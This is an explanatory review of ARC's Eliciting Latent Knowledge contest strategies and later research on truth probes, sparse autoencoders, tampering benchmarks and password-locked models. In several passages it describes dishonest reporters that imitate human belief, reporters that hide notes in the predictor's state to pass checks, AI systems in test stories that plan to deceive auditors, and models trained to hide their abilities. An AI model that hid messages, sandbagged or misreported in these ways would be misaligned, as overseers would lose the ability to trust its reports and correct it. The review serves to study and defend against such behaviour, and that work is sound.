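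One author, Samuel Marks, who is listed last on the paper, won a prize for the continuity strategy, not this one. He may well have known of the other strategies, since ARC described them all in the post that announced his prize, but the paper does not say that he brought any of them to the project. Its text uses the contest's vocabulary once, where it interprets the auditing result as "eliciting the latent knowledge" of the misaligned model. Denamganaï explicitly connects the method to the ELK problem, but not to any contest entry. Denamganaï writes that anyone who labels a description of an activation as true or false has either solved ELK or assumed it away.

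## What became of the other winning strategies?

None of the other winning strategies seems to have grown into a line of research. Abram Demski's proposal came closest. Another researcher explained it at length in July 2022 and tried unsuccessfully to repair it. Some later methods resemble other entries, but only in sharing an idea.

Each of these entrants looked for a measurable difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, other than their answers in training, and proposed rewarding the trait associated with the honest one, the direct translator. ARC replied by describing predictors for which the difference disappears or reverses.

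### A screen that goes up ever faster

Sam Marks's strategy relies on a person's beliefs sometimes changing sharply when the world has barely changed. The Alignment Research Center explained it with a thief who repeatedly tries to steal the diamond. The screen takes 1 second to go up in front of the camera on the first attempt, and the time halves with each new attempt, to about 4 milliseconds on the ninth and about 2 on the tenth. If the camera records a frame every 3 milliseconds, at least one frame of the ninth video shows the screen on its way up, but on the tenth attempt the whole movement can fit between two frames.

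A person watching the videos sees a theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth, so the human simulator reverses its answer between the ninth attempt and the tenth. The direct translator reports a theft both times, because almost nothing has changed in the vault. The simulator's answer jumps because it infers the state of the world from the footage, and similar footage can come from very different worlds.

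To use this in training, the designers would collect pairs of cases in which the predictor's states *s* and *s*′ are close together. They would ask the reporter about something that ought to vary smoothly, such as the diamond's distance from its pedestal, and add a penalty such as

[*r*(*s*) − *r*(*s*′)]²,

where *r*(*s*) is the distance the reporter gives for state *s*. If the thief has carried the diamond 20 meters away in both the ninth and tenth attempts, the direct translator answers 20 and 20 and pays nothing. The human simulator answers 20 and 0 and pays 400.

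The penalty can fail because it measures closeness in the predictor's activations rather than in the world. ARC imagined a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. One state might include "the diamond is in the thief's bag" and another "the diamond is not in the thief's bag". Because the sentences differ by one short word, the activations could be nearly identical. If a screen shows the same film in both cases, the human simulator answers 0 and 0 and gets no penalty. The direct translator answers 20 and 0 and gets a penalty of 400, so the penalty now favors the wrong reporter.

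The designers could try to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly. ARC was unsure whether a smooth representation always exists, and noted that the world itself changes abruptly. For example, if two balls roll up a hill with slightly different momentum, one can just clear the top while the other just fails to, and a few seconds later they are far apart. ARC had neither found nor received a definition of continuity that the direct translator satisfies better than the human simulator.

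A search for Marks's submission found no published text. He later used other methods to study what models know. The 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders, which he co-wrote, found that claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more often true. This loosely resembles his strategy of penalizing a reporter for jumps, though the researchers were comparing finished descriptions.

### Reading less of the predictor

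Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Holden Karnofsky, Thane Ruthenis, Maria Shakhova and Kevin Wang tried to limit how much of the predictor the reporter can use. A human simulator has to read what the footage shows, which may take thousands of activations. A direct translator has to read the results the predictor used to work out the footage, such as the diamond's location. If those take up fewer activations, a penalty for reading many activations favors an honest reporter.

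The entrants had several ways to impose the limit, and many combined them. The simplest was to count the activations that the reporter reads. Another was to train a reconstructor to recreate parts of the footage from only those activations, and to penalize the reporter when the reconstructor succeeds. Entrants also proposed making the reporter do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor, or giving many reporters different random parts of the predictor in the hope that some would be honest.

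Letting the reporter choose what to read in each case has a weakness that ARC knew about before the contest. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and returns later for the diamond. Once the tampering has succeeded, the reporter needs very little information to predict that a person will believe the diamond is safe. To determine whether it is safe, the reporter has to track everything the thief does afterward. It can therefore answer honestly in ordinary cases and switch to imitating the person's belief in this one, where honesty matters most. The reconstructor has the same weakness, because the few activations that reveal the person's belief may contain little information about the rest of the footage.

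The designers could instead decide in advance which activations the reporter may read for each question. That would suit a predictor that simulates the vault point by point, since facts about the pedestal would always be in the same place. But if the predictor lists claims in its own language, in the order it infers them, the diamond's location might be third on the list in one case and nine-hundredth in another, and a reporter restricted to fixed positions often couldn't find it.

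Random selection depends on numbers. Suppose that honest translation requires 1,000 particular activations, that imitation requires 10 others, and that each reporter receives any given activation with probability *p*. The chance that a reporter can translate but not imitate is

*p*¹⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − *p*¹⁰),

which is at most about 0.0037, or 1 in 270, whatever the value of *p*. These invented numbers are not quite bad enough for a counterexample. An ensemble of a few thousand reporters would contain several that could only be honest, and ARC thought that getting even one direct translator into an ensemble would be most of the battle. To defeat the strategy, the breaker has to assume a wider gap, or a predictor that repeats the clue to human belief in many places.

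ARC was somewhat unsure whether an entry deserved a prize if it failed for a reason very similar to the published one. Most entries had additional ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample.

ARC did not say who had proposed which version, so it is difficult to match later work to an entry. A search for Ruthenis's submission found no published text. Hilton later worked at ARC, but on its newer research program. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to language models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, and a sparse probe may read only a few of them, which is the same restriction as in the contest idea. Their work did not continue that idea, because they wanted to find out where a model represents a feature, not to make a reporter honest.

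### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately the anonymous "P", proposed using another model, a compressor, to turn the predictor's state *s* into a shorter summary *Z*, which is all the reporter sees. Training rewards the compressor if *Z* is enough to answer a large set of questions, and penalizes it either for the length of *Z* or for how well yet another model can recreate the footage from *Z*. They hope *Z* will keep the facts needed for a truthful answer but not the visual details needed to work out what a person would think.

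This shifts the risk to the compressor, which can run its own human simulator. It can estimate how probable a person watching the footage would find each set of answers, and give the more probable sets shorter codes. In the best such code, a set of answers with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits. If the person would be 97 percent sure that the diamond is safe, recording "safe" takes 0.04 bits and recording a theft takes about 5. According to the Alignment Research Center, such a code is substantially shorter than any that would help a direct translator, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. The code also reproduces the human simulator's errors.

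Computing this code may be infeasible. Forty yes/no questions have about a trillion possible sets of answers, and the simplest method has to go through all of them. Some settings allow approximations that take little computation, but ARC called it a further pessimistic assumption that a compressor could rely on one. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. This objection is milder than the one to continuity, and researchers could test it by training compressors and seeing which of the two they do.

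A search did not find the text of Jermyn and Schiefer's entry. They published an ELK proposal on LessWrong in 2022, but its title is about making the reporter care about the predictor's beliefs, which suggests a different idea from their entry. Nobody can trace P's later work unless P identifies it.

Natural language autoencoders also compress a model's state into a short summary, but their incentive is nearly the opposite of the 2022 strategy's. That strategy would have penalized the copying that some verbalizers learned, because copying makes the original input easy to recover.

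### Changing the predictor's mind

Demski's strategy tests the reporter on events that never happened. Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, gives the reporter two jobs. It answers questions from the predictor's state, and it also knows how to alter that state so that the predictor reasons as if some answer had been different. A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. A person takes an ordinary case and asks the reporter about it.
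2. The person picks a different answer to one question, for example that the diamond is gone although the video still shows it.
3. The system looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer, then recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on what it changed.
4. The reporter, which isn't told about the change, answers further questions about the altered state, and the person judges whether its answers are plausible.

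The person has an advantage in the last step because they chose the change and know that the diamond is gone. A human simulator predicts what an ordinary viewer would believe from the video, so it answers that the diamond is on its pedestal, and the person can mark this wrong. A direct translator should pass, since changing the predictor's belief about the diamond also changes whatever it infers from that belief. This method lets people label cases far beyond their own skill, because nobody has to carry out the theft or understand it.

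Demski had considered a simpler test, which looks for computations inside the network whose causes and effects mirror those in the world. In a computer model of a hurricane, for example, changing the air pressure at one point affects neighboring points much as it would in the real storm. But the computation stops mirroring the world when a system reasons backward from evidence. If the predictor infers a break-in from a broken lock, the lock comes first in its computation, although the break-in came first in the world. Demski therefore wanted to intervene on the predictor's beliefs, which requires a reporter that can translate them.

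A dishonest reporter can pass the test by leaving itself a note. When asked to make the diamond disappear, it writes "pretend that the diamond is gone" in an unimportant corner of the predictor's state. Later it reads the note and answers as a person given that instruction would. Demski described this failure in the essay, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained why training would encourage it. Adding a note is a much smaller change than consistently revising everything the predictor represents about the diamond, so a search for the smallest change will find the note, and all the later answers will agree with it. ARC also doubted that anyone could make the intended change cleanly if the relevant facts were scattered across the network.

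Demski noticed that the cheating reporter always looks in the same place for its note, and asked whether this could be the basis of a repair. A participant in SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, took up the question in July 2022. The participant pointed out that a reporter could spread its note over many places, then tried several other repairs:

- Adding random noise to the predictor might erase the note, but a reporter can write it redundantly. The noise might also disturb an honest reporter more than a dishonest one.
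- Penalizing large changes as well as adding noise would limit redundancy. But if the predictor's knowledge of the diamond is scattered, even a redundant note may be smaller than the honest change.
- Having one reporter make the change and another answer the questions works only if the second can't read the first one's code. Separately trained reporters might settle on similar codes.

The most promising repair used the compression strategy. One reporter would alter the full state, a compressor would shorten the result, and a second reporter would answer from the short version. The compressor should discard any note from the first reporter to the second that has no effect on the forecast. But the participant saw that a note could survive if the first reporter hid it in details that do affect the forecast. Training would also push the reporters to find such a hiding place together, because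 the system would have to penalize both whenever one was caught. The participant concluded that all these measures make it harder to pass a note, but none makes it impossible.

The July post builds directly on Demski's proposal and tries to improve it. The work remained theoretical, and most of the post explained Demski's reasoning.

Demski's own essay already leads away from interventions. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and concludes that the last one will fall. If something outside the predictor's view held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall. By a test based on interventions, the predictor therefore never knew that the domino would fall, which seems wrong. Demski preferred conditional probabilities, which ask how well what the reporter says matches what is true across the cases that might arise. The ideal reporter would then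 answer a question *X* with

P(*X* | *t*),

where P is the probability a person would assign after perfect reasoning and *t* is the complete record of the predictor's computation. Demski admitted that this is a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and see what they can work out. It was meant as a target for practical methods to approximate. If people could ever have good reason to trust some better reporter, perfect reasoning would already take that reporter's advice into account.

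In March 2022 another post addressed the separate question of how much computation a reporter might need. Other posts and comments linked to the essay as late as November 2025, and several of them were about what words mean. People seem to have stayed interested in the essay's philosophy longer than in its training strategy.

The best-known work that resembles the strategy is on causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues run a network on two inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as a simple, human-readable model of the task predicts. They published the basic method in 2021, before the contest, so it can't descend from Demski's entry. It is also closer to the test Demski rejected, because it compares the network's computation with a causal model written by people. In later work they searched for the directions in the activations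 that represent each variable, rather than assuming that each variable has its own neurons. This helps when a fact is spread over many neurons, but a person still has to supply the model. An undated report written in collaboration with Sammy Martin proposes a reporter built on an assumed causal structure, together with a debate about counterfactuals. It shares Demski's interest in causes, but that alone doesn't show that it came from Demski's entry.

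### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed approaching the hard case gradually, by training a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each a little stronger than the last, and a reporter for each. Training penalizes a reporter for differing from the previous one, not for being complicated. For the weakest predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer correctly, so the first reporter has a good chance of being honest. Small updates are meant to keep the later reporters honest too.

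To illustrate the advantage with invented numbers, suppose that each improvement to the predictor adds 50 bits to the description of the direct translator, and that a human simulator takes 500 bits to describe. After 20 improvements, the translator has grown by 1,000 bits, so a penalty on total length would favor the simulator, but a penalty on each change would still favor the translator because 50 bits is less than 500. The Alignment Research Center compared this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

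The plan fails if a predictor acquires a new way of thinking all at once. ARC's example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A predictor can forecast the grid cell by cell or by following gliders, which are patterns that travel across it. It might begin with cells, then give a glider-based forecast 1 percent of the weight in its prediction, then 2 percent, and so on. The forecasts change gradually, but the direct translator suddenly needs a method for interpreting gliders. If that method takes 1,000 bits and a human simulator takes 500, the reporter is shorter if it adds the simulator instead. It then reports honestly on whatever the predictor represents as cells and gives the answers a person would give about the rest. As the predictor comes to rely on gliders, less of the reporter's output is honest.

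A builder could object that a predictor with two methods of prediction would need to translate between them, and that the reporter could use that translator. ARC replied that in the cases it cared about, translation is more complicated than either method, so the predictor would gain more by improving the new method until it replaced the old one. This counterexample is logically possible, but it also assumes that real networks develop in such jumps during training, which is an empirical question.

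Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the closest well-known later experiments, on weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. They trained strong language models on answers from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and the strong models usually did better than their teachers. In one variant they passed the labels up through models of intermediate size, which helped on chess puzzles. These small steps resemble those in the contest strategy, but each model learned from the previous model's answers, and nothing penalized changes to a reporter.

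### Making the predictor think in human terms

The last strategy makes the reporter's honesty useful for the predictor's own forecasts. The predictor runs for a while and reaches a state S. The reporter translates S into S′, a state of a person's model of the world, and a second AI system that reasons in human terms works on S′. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor combines it with S to finish its forecast. An honest translation lets the predictor hand part of its reasoning to the second system. If the reporter is a human simulator, it has to do all the person's reasoning just to produce S′, so the second system has nothing useful to add.

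But the predictor can also hand over work through a false description. The Alignment Research Center imagined a predictor that needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter describes a vault with a computer in the corner that is running this calculation and whose output will determine what happens next. The second system then works out the result, which saves the predictor computation even though S′ has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

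*ELK Proposal* (Turner, 2022) describes nearly the same design in more detail, but Turner is not on the list of winners, and it is unclear whether his text was the unattributed entry ARC meant. In one of his examples, the predictor thinks for a third of the available time, a frozen imitation of a human thinks for the next third, and the predictor finishes. The system uses the same encoder to translate at these handoffs and to answer a person's questions. Turner would vary the timing at random during training so that the encoder couldn't distinguish translating to get help from translating to make a report. It therefore couldn't be honest only when it needed help.

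Evan Hubinger found a counterexample to this version. The encoder could calculate what many imaginary extra cameras would show and pass those pictures to the human imitation. In training, the pictures are accurate and help the imitation as much as a direct translation would. In a harder case, the thief's tampering would fool the imaginary cameras too, so the pictures would still show the diamond even though the predictor had the information that it was gone. Turner accepted the objection and estimated a 90 percent chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

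Turner's design and the one by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar both assume that the most useful message is a true one. In the later tests of natural language autoencoders, this held only early in training.

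## Which winners kept studying what models know but do not say?

At least five of the 32 winners listed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published work on finding out what a model takes to be true when its outputs don't show it: Samuel Marks, Oam Patel, Vikrant Varma, Stefan Schouten and Nate Thomas. None of this work used the strategy that had won the prize. Four of the five used or tested the same technique, searching a model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The best-known version came from researchers who weren't on the list, and Varma helped show why it falls short of what ARC had asked for.

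### A direction for truth

When a language model reads a sentence, one can picture its activations at a given layer as a point in a space that often has several thousand dimensions. If the points for true sentences tend to lie toward one side of the space and the points for false sentences toward the other, a simple classifier can tell them apart. A linear probe gives a sentence with activations *x* the probability

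p(*x*) = σ(θ·*x* + b),

where θ is a direction in the space, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Such a probe is a very small reporter, which answers only one question, whether the sentence is true.

Researchers usually find θ from sentences that people have labeled, which brings back the problem of 2021. A probe that detects what people would believe fits those labels as well as a probe that detects truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

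1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Give both texts to the model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train the probe so that its probabilities for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, make the following sum as small as possible on average:

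[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5 and 0.5, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. The second term is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. It is also 0.01 for 0.1 and 0.9, so the sum of the two terms doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires some labels, and outlined a way to choose between the readings without labels.

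"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on labeled examples gave 83.7 percent.

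A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for ELK than the four-point advantage. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, since a model that imitates text may then give wrong answers too. With this prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the activations still held the right answers while the outputs got worse. The prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes from one model.

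### What Alice thinks

Varma had won his prize jointly with Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar. A year after CCS appeared, he and five colleagues at Google showed that the consistency it looks for is not specific to knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, began with a short proof. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter *z*, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that answers p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

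[*h* − *h*]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the best possible score. It reports perfectly on the letter *z* and has nothing to do with truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the same problem affects imperfect probes. One can turn a probe that detects truth into one that detects another property by replacing both of its probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on every question where the two properties disagree. With a small correction that makes the loss symmetrical, the altered probe scores exactly as well as the original. The theorems show only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them, so the researchers turned to experiments.

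Their first test used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, CCS separated favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, while many of the probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts without error. Two standard methods that do not use consistency, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, failed in the same way. All three methods seem to pick up whatever varies most prominently in the activations.

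The second test replaced the stray word with a person. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a third test, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on the text being classified. Earlier examples showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly got this test right.

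Alice is close to a human simulator. A person who believes that the diamond is in the vault also believes that it isn't gone, so a person's mistaken beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, and a test of consistency can't separate H(v(*s*)) from T(*s*). Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what those people write. They therefore expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem, even if those methods test for more kinds of consistency. The probe here may have found, in a real network, something like the computation of an onlooker's beliefs that ARC had to imagine in 2021.

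The word "may" is needed because the probe might only detect whether two words in each Alice prompt match: her verdict and the proposed answer that follows it. Alice also had to be more emphatic before the effect was as clear in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. Neither point is a defence of CCS, since a probe that only matches words doesn't detect knowledge either.

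Farquhar and colleagues cite ARC's 2021 report as the source of the problem and thank Paul Christiano for comments or conversations. They don't present their work as a continuation of the contest, and they don't use Varma's entry.

Others tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends the subtraction in the method's third step. It sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes within each one, so that a difference like "banana" versus "shed" drops out before the activations reach the probe. This deals with stray features, but it doesn't distinguish what a model believes from what it thinks someone else believes.

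EleutherAI, an open research group, also built on CCS. On its undated project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem and describes CCS as the starting point for its own work. The project clearly grew out of the 2021 report. The page doesn't mention the contest or Curtis Huebner, the winner who seemed most likely to be connected to the project, so it gives no reason to count him among the winners who kept studying ELK.

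### Probes trained on labels

Patel and Marks used labels instead. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues aimed to change what a model says as well as read what it knows. Li and Patel, both at Harvard, contributed equally. They worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Jacob Hilton, another prize winner, had helped write it in 2021.

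The method has two stages. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information between words, to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3 percent of the time. They then chose the 48 most accurate heads and pushed their activations in the "true" direction at every word the model wrote. The push was

α σ θ,

where θ is the direction, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength (they settled on 15 for the main model).

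On Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the main score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise do well by answering "I have no comment" every time. A stronger intervention made the models give that answer more often. The improvement was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, from 27.8 to 31.9 percent. When Li and colleagues let each method learn from only 5 percent of the questions, plain LLaMA scored 49.5 percent when shown a few worked examples and 43.5 percent with the intervention. Using both raised the score to 51.4 percent.

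Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA's activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate than its written answers. That gap overstates the hidden knowledge, because a probe choosing between "true" and "false" is right half the time by guessing, while a model that has to write an answer has no such baseline. Still, shifting the activations along the direction associated with truth changed the model's answers, which is evidence that the probes found something the model uses.

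Many people believe the wrong answers to TruthfulQA's questions, so a reporter that imitated those people would fail. This makes TruthfulQA look well suited to ELK, but its questions cover only what humans already know, because the labels come from people who had looked up the right answers. Li and colleagues take the phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" from CCS and don't cite ARC's 2021 report, so their link to the original problem is indirect.

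Marks cites the report directly. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, open with the wish for a technique that determines whether a model believes a statement, and refer to ARC's 2021 report for it. They gave three sizes of the LLaMA-2 model simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", chosen so that the model almost certainly knew whether they were true. They then found the direction by subtracting one average from another,

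θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation for the true statements and μ⁻ is the average for the false ones. Li and colleagues had already used this difference to steer their models, and had found that it worked better than the direction from a trained probe.

A direction that separates true from false statements about cities might only measure how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark therefore added statements for which truth and likelihood conflict. For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63 in the negated statements about cities and −0.89 in negated translations from Spanish. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on such data, so likelihood alone couldn't explain the truth directions.

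The directions also became more general as the models grew. True statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" lay on opposite sides in the 13-billion-parameter model but on the same side in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons could classify translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy.

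To check that the model used the direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to its activations while it read a false translation, and measured how far its verdict moved toward "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident as it is about real truths. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions learned from statements about cities and their negations:

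| How the researchers found the direction | Making false statements pass as true | Making true statements pass as false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Probe trained by logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The three kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a probe has found what the model relies on. A direction learned only from likely and unlikely text was useless for classifying many of the statements, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, and this result remained unexplained.

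Marks and Tegmark acknowledge the important limitation for ELK. Because they use simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". These are the easy cases from the 2021 ELK report, where the direct translator and the human simulator agree. The paper shows that large models contain something a reporter could use, but not whether a probe would be a direct translator or a human simulator.

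Schouten later found, however, that a statement's place along the truth direction depends on the text before it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis. If the premise says that four children are playing in water, a probe should become more confident that the children are wet, and it generally did. But an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, should make no difference.

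The researchers divided the effect of these irrelevant premises by the effect of the proper one, so a perfect probe would score 0. A logistic-regression probe trained without premises on school science questions was 93 percent accurate, but it scored 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, meaning that both changed its output about as much as the proper premise did. Training on examples with premises reduced the scores to 0.52 and 0.58, still far from 0.

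The experiments also bear on whether a probe measures the model's own beliefs or the claims in the text it is given. Schouten and colleagues found that when the two conflicted, a version of the OLMo model trained to follow instructions leaned more toward accepting the text. A probe on such a model may detect what follows from the conversation so far, which is a problem for an overseer if the AI system wrote that conversation.

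Schouten and colleagues discuss the papers by Li and Patel, Marks and Tegmark, and Farquhar and Varma, so this one article connects the later work of four winners. It doesn't cite ARC's report. (The "ARC" in its reference list is a set of school science questions.)

All of these experiments used models that are now years out of date. More recently, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied why the directions exist in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. They found signs of the same pattern in ordinary language models.

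If the direction also arises this way in large models, it may not be quite what ARC wanted. Popular errors appear together too, for instance in the writing of people who share them. A direction that tracks which statements appear together could separate truth from error on simple facts and still match human belief where everyone is mistaken.

### Many directions at once

A truth probe looks for one direction that a researcher has chosen in advance. Hoagy Cunningham, another prize winner, worked on a method that looks for many directions without choosing any. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary:

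*x* ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction, and each c measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalizes the total size of the c's, so only a few features are active at a time. This is meant to make each feature correspond to something a person can name.

A sparse autoencoder resembles the most common proposal in Cunningham's prize category, guessing the predictor's activations, because both involve rebuilding activations from a restricted description. But the autoencoder's description is a list of numbers and isn't required to answer a question truthfully. ARC's summary doesn't show whether Cunningham's own entry proposed guessing activations.

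Sparse autoencoders also do not address the central difficulty of ELK. A dictionary might contain one feature for "the diamond is in the vault" and another for "an onlooker would think so", and somebody would have to tell them apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention that the dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict, and that a person or another model has to work out what each feature means.

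Sparse autoencoders attracted several winners. Cunningham and his coauthors thank Adam Jermyn and Curtis Huebner for feedback on drafts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, who had won a prize together, among the researchers behind Anthropic's own dictionaries in 2023. Varma worked on an improved design, the gated sparse autoencoder, which *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites. As that title suggests, researchers were still trying to make the method more reliable. By October 2026 there was enough work for a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), which covers uses from search engines to making models forget. Of the methods winners took up after the contest, this one has probably spread furthest, but mostly among people with aims other than ELK.

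### A vault written in Python

Nate Thomas worked on the experiment closest to ARC's original example, the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into short computer programs for a language model to read. All five authors, including Thomas, worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

Each program creates a vault that contains an object called "Diamond". A protector and a robber then make several changes to the vault. The three measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A model learns to predict these measurements, like the predictor in ARC's story. The task is to turn this model into a classifier that detects whether the diamond is really there.

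In a simple program, the robber takes the diamond and all three measurements show the theft. A harder program has already rewritten the vault to report the right shine and print "Diamond" whatever it holds. The robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, so all three measurements come out positive.

The training data follow the division between easy and hard cases in the 2021 report. There are 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always agree with the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted programs, every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. In another 40 percent, the measurements are all positive and the diamond is there. The researchers know the truth in every case but withhold it during training. They score a method by how often it ranks a real diamond above a fake one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

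A model trained in the obvious way can learn to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. That answer is always right on the trusted programs and always wrong on the fakes, as the human simulator's is. When the researchers supplied the true labels, the model learned the task easily, so it could recognize the fakes. The difficulty was getting it to report them without those labels.

Another of the four datasets consists of stories in which an AI system has to earn a certain profit and may instead plan to deceive its auditors. GPT-4 wrote the stories and labeled what the auditors would find and whether the money was there, so "truth" here means GPT-4's answer. On most of the datasets, the techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines but did worse than training on the true labels.

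Such a benchmark offers a way to measure progress, which ARC's paper exercise lacked. It also suits mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach ARC turned to after the contest. But success on it wouldn't meet the contest's standard, because people wrote all 76 of the harder templates and understand every trick in them.

Fabien Roger and colleagues say the ELK report inspired the vault programs, so the benchmark grew out of the problem ARC posed. The benchmark doesn't use a sequence of reporters, the idea in Thomas's entry with Beth Barnes. Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on the benchmark, hadn't won prizes.

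### Models built to hide something

Roger and Greenblatt next worked with a prize winner, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Cambridge. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models that can do something but don't show it. A developer who tests such a model for dangerous abilities might wrongly conclude that it is safe.

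The researchers made models of this kind on purpose by training a capable model to give its own good answers when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password.

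Restoring a model's hidden performance was often easy. For tasks that call for long answers, such as code or mathematics, one good example could restore most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. Without good examples, rewarding the model for its better attempts often worked too, provided the researchers could recognize a good answer and the examples they started from weren't too poor.

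That condition separates this work from ELK. Someone who can recognize good code can reward it, but the owner of the SmartVault can't recognize a true report about tampering that nobody understands. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the methods may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people providing demonstrations. They compare their models with earlier ones that misbehave on a secret trigger, and they write about abilities throughout, not beliefs. The paper is related to the contest's question but is not an attempt to answer it.

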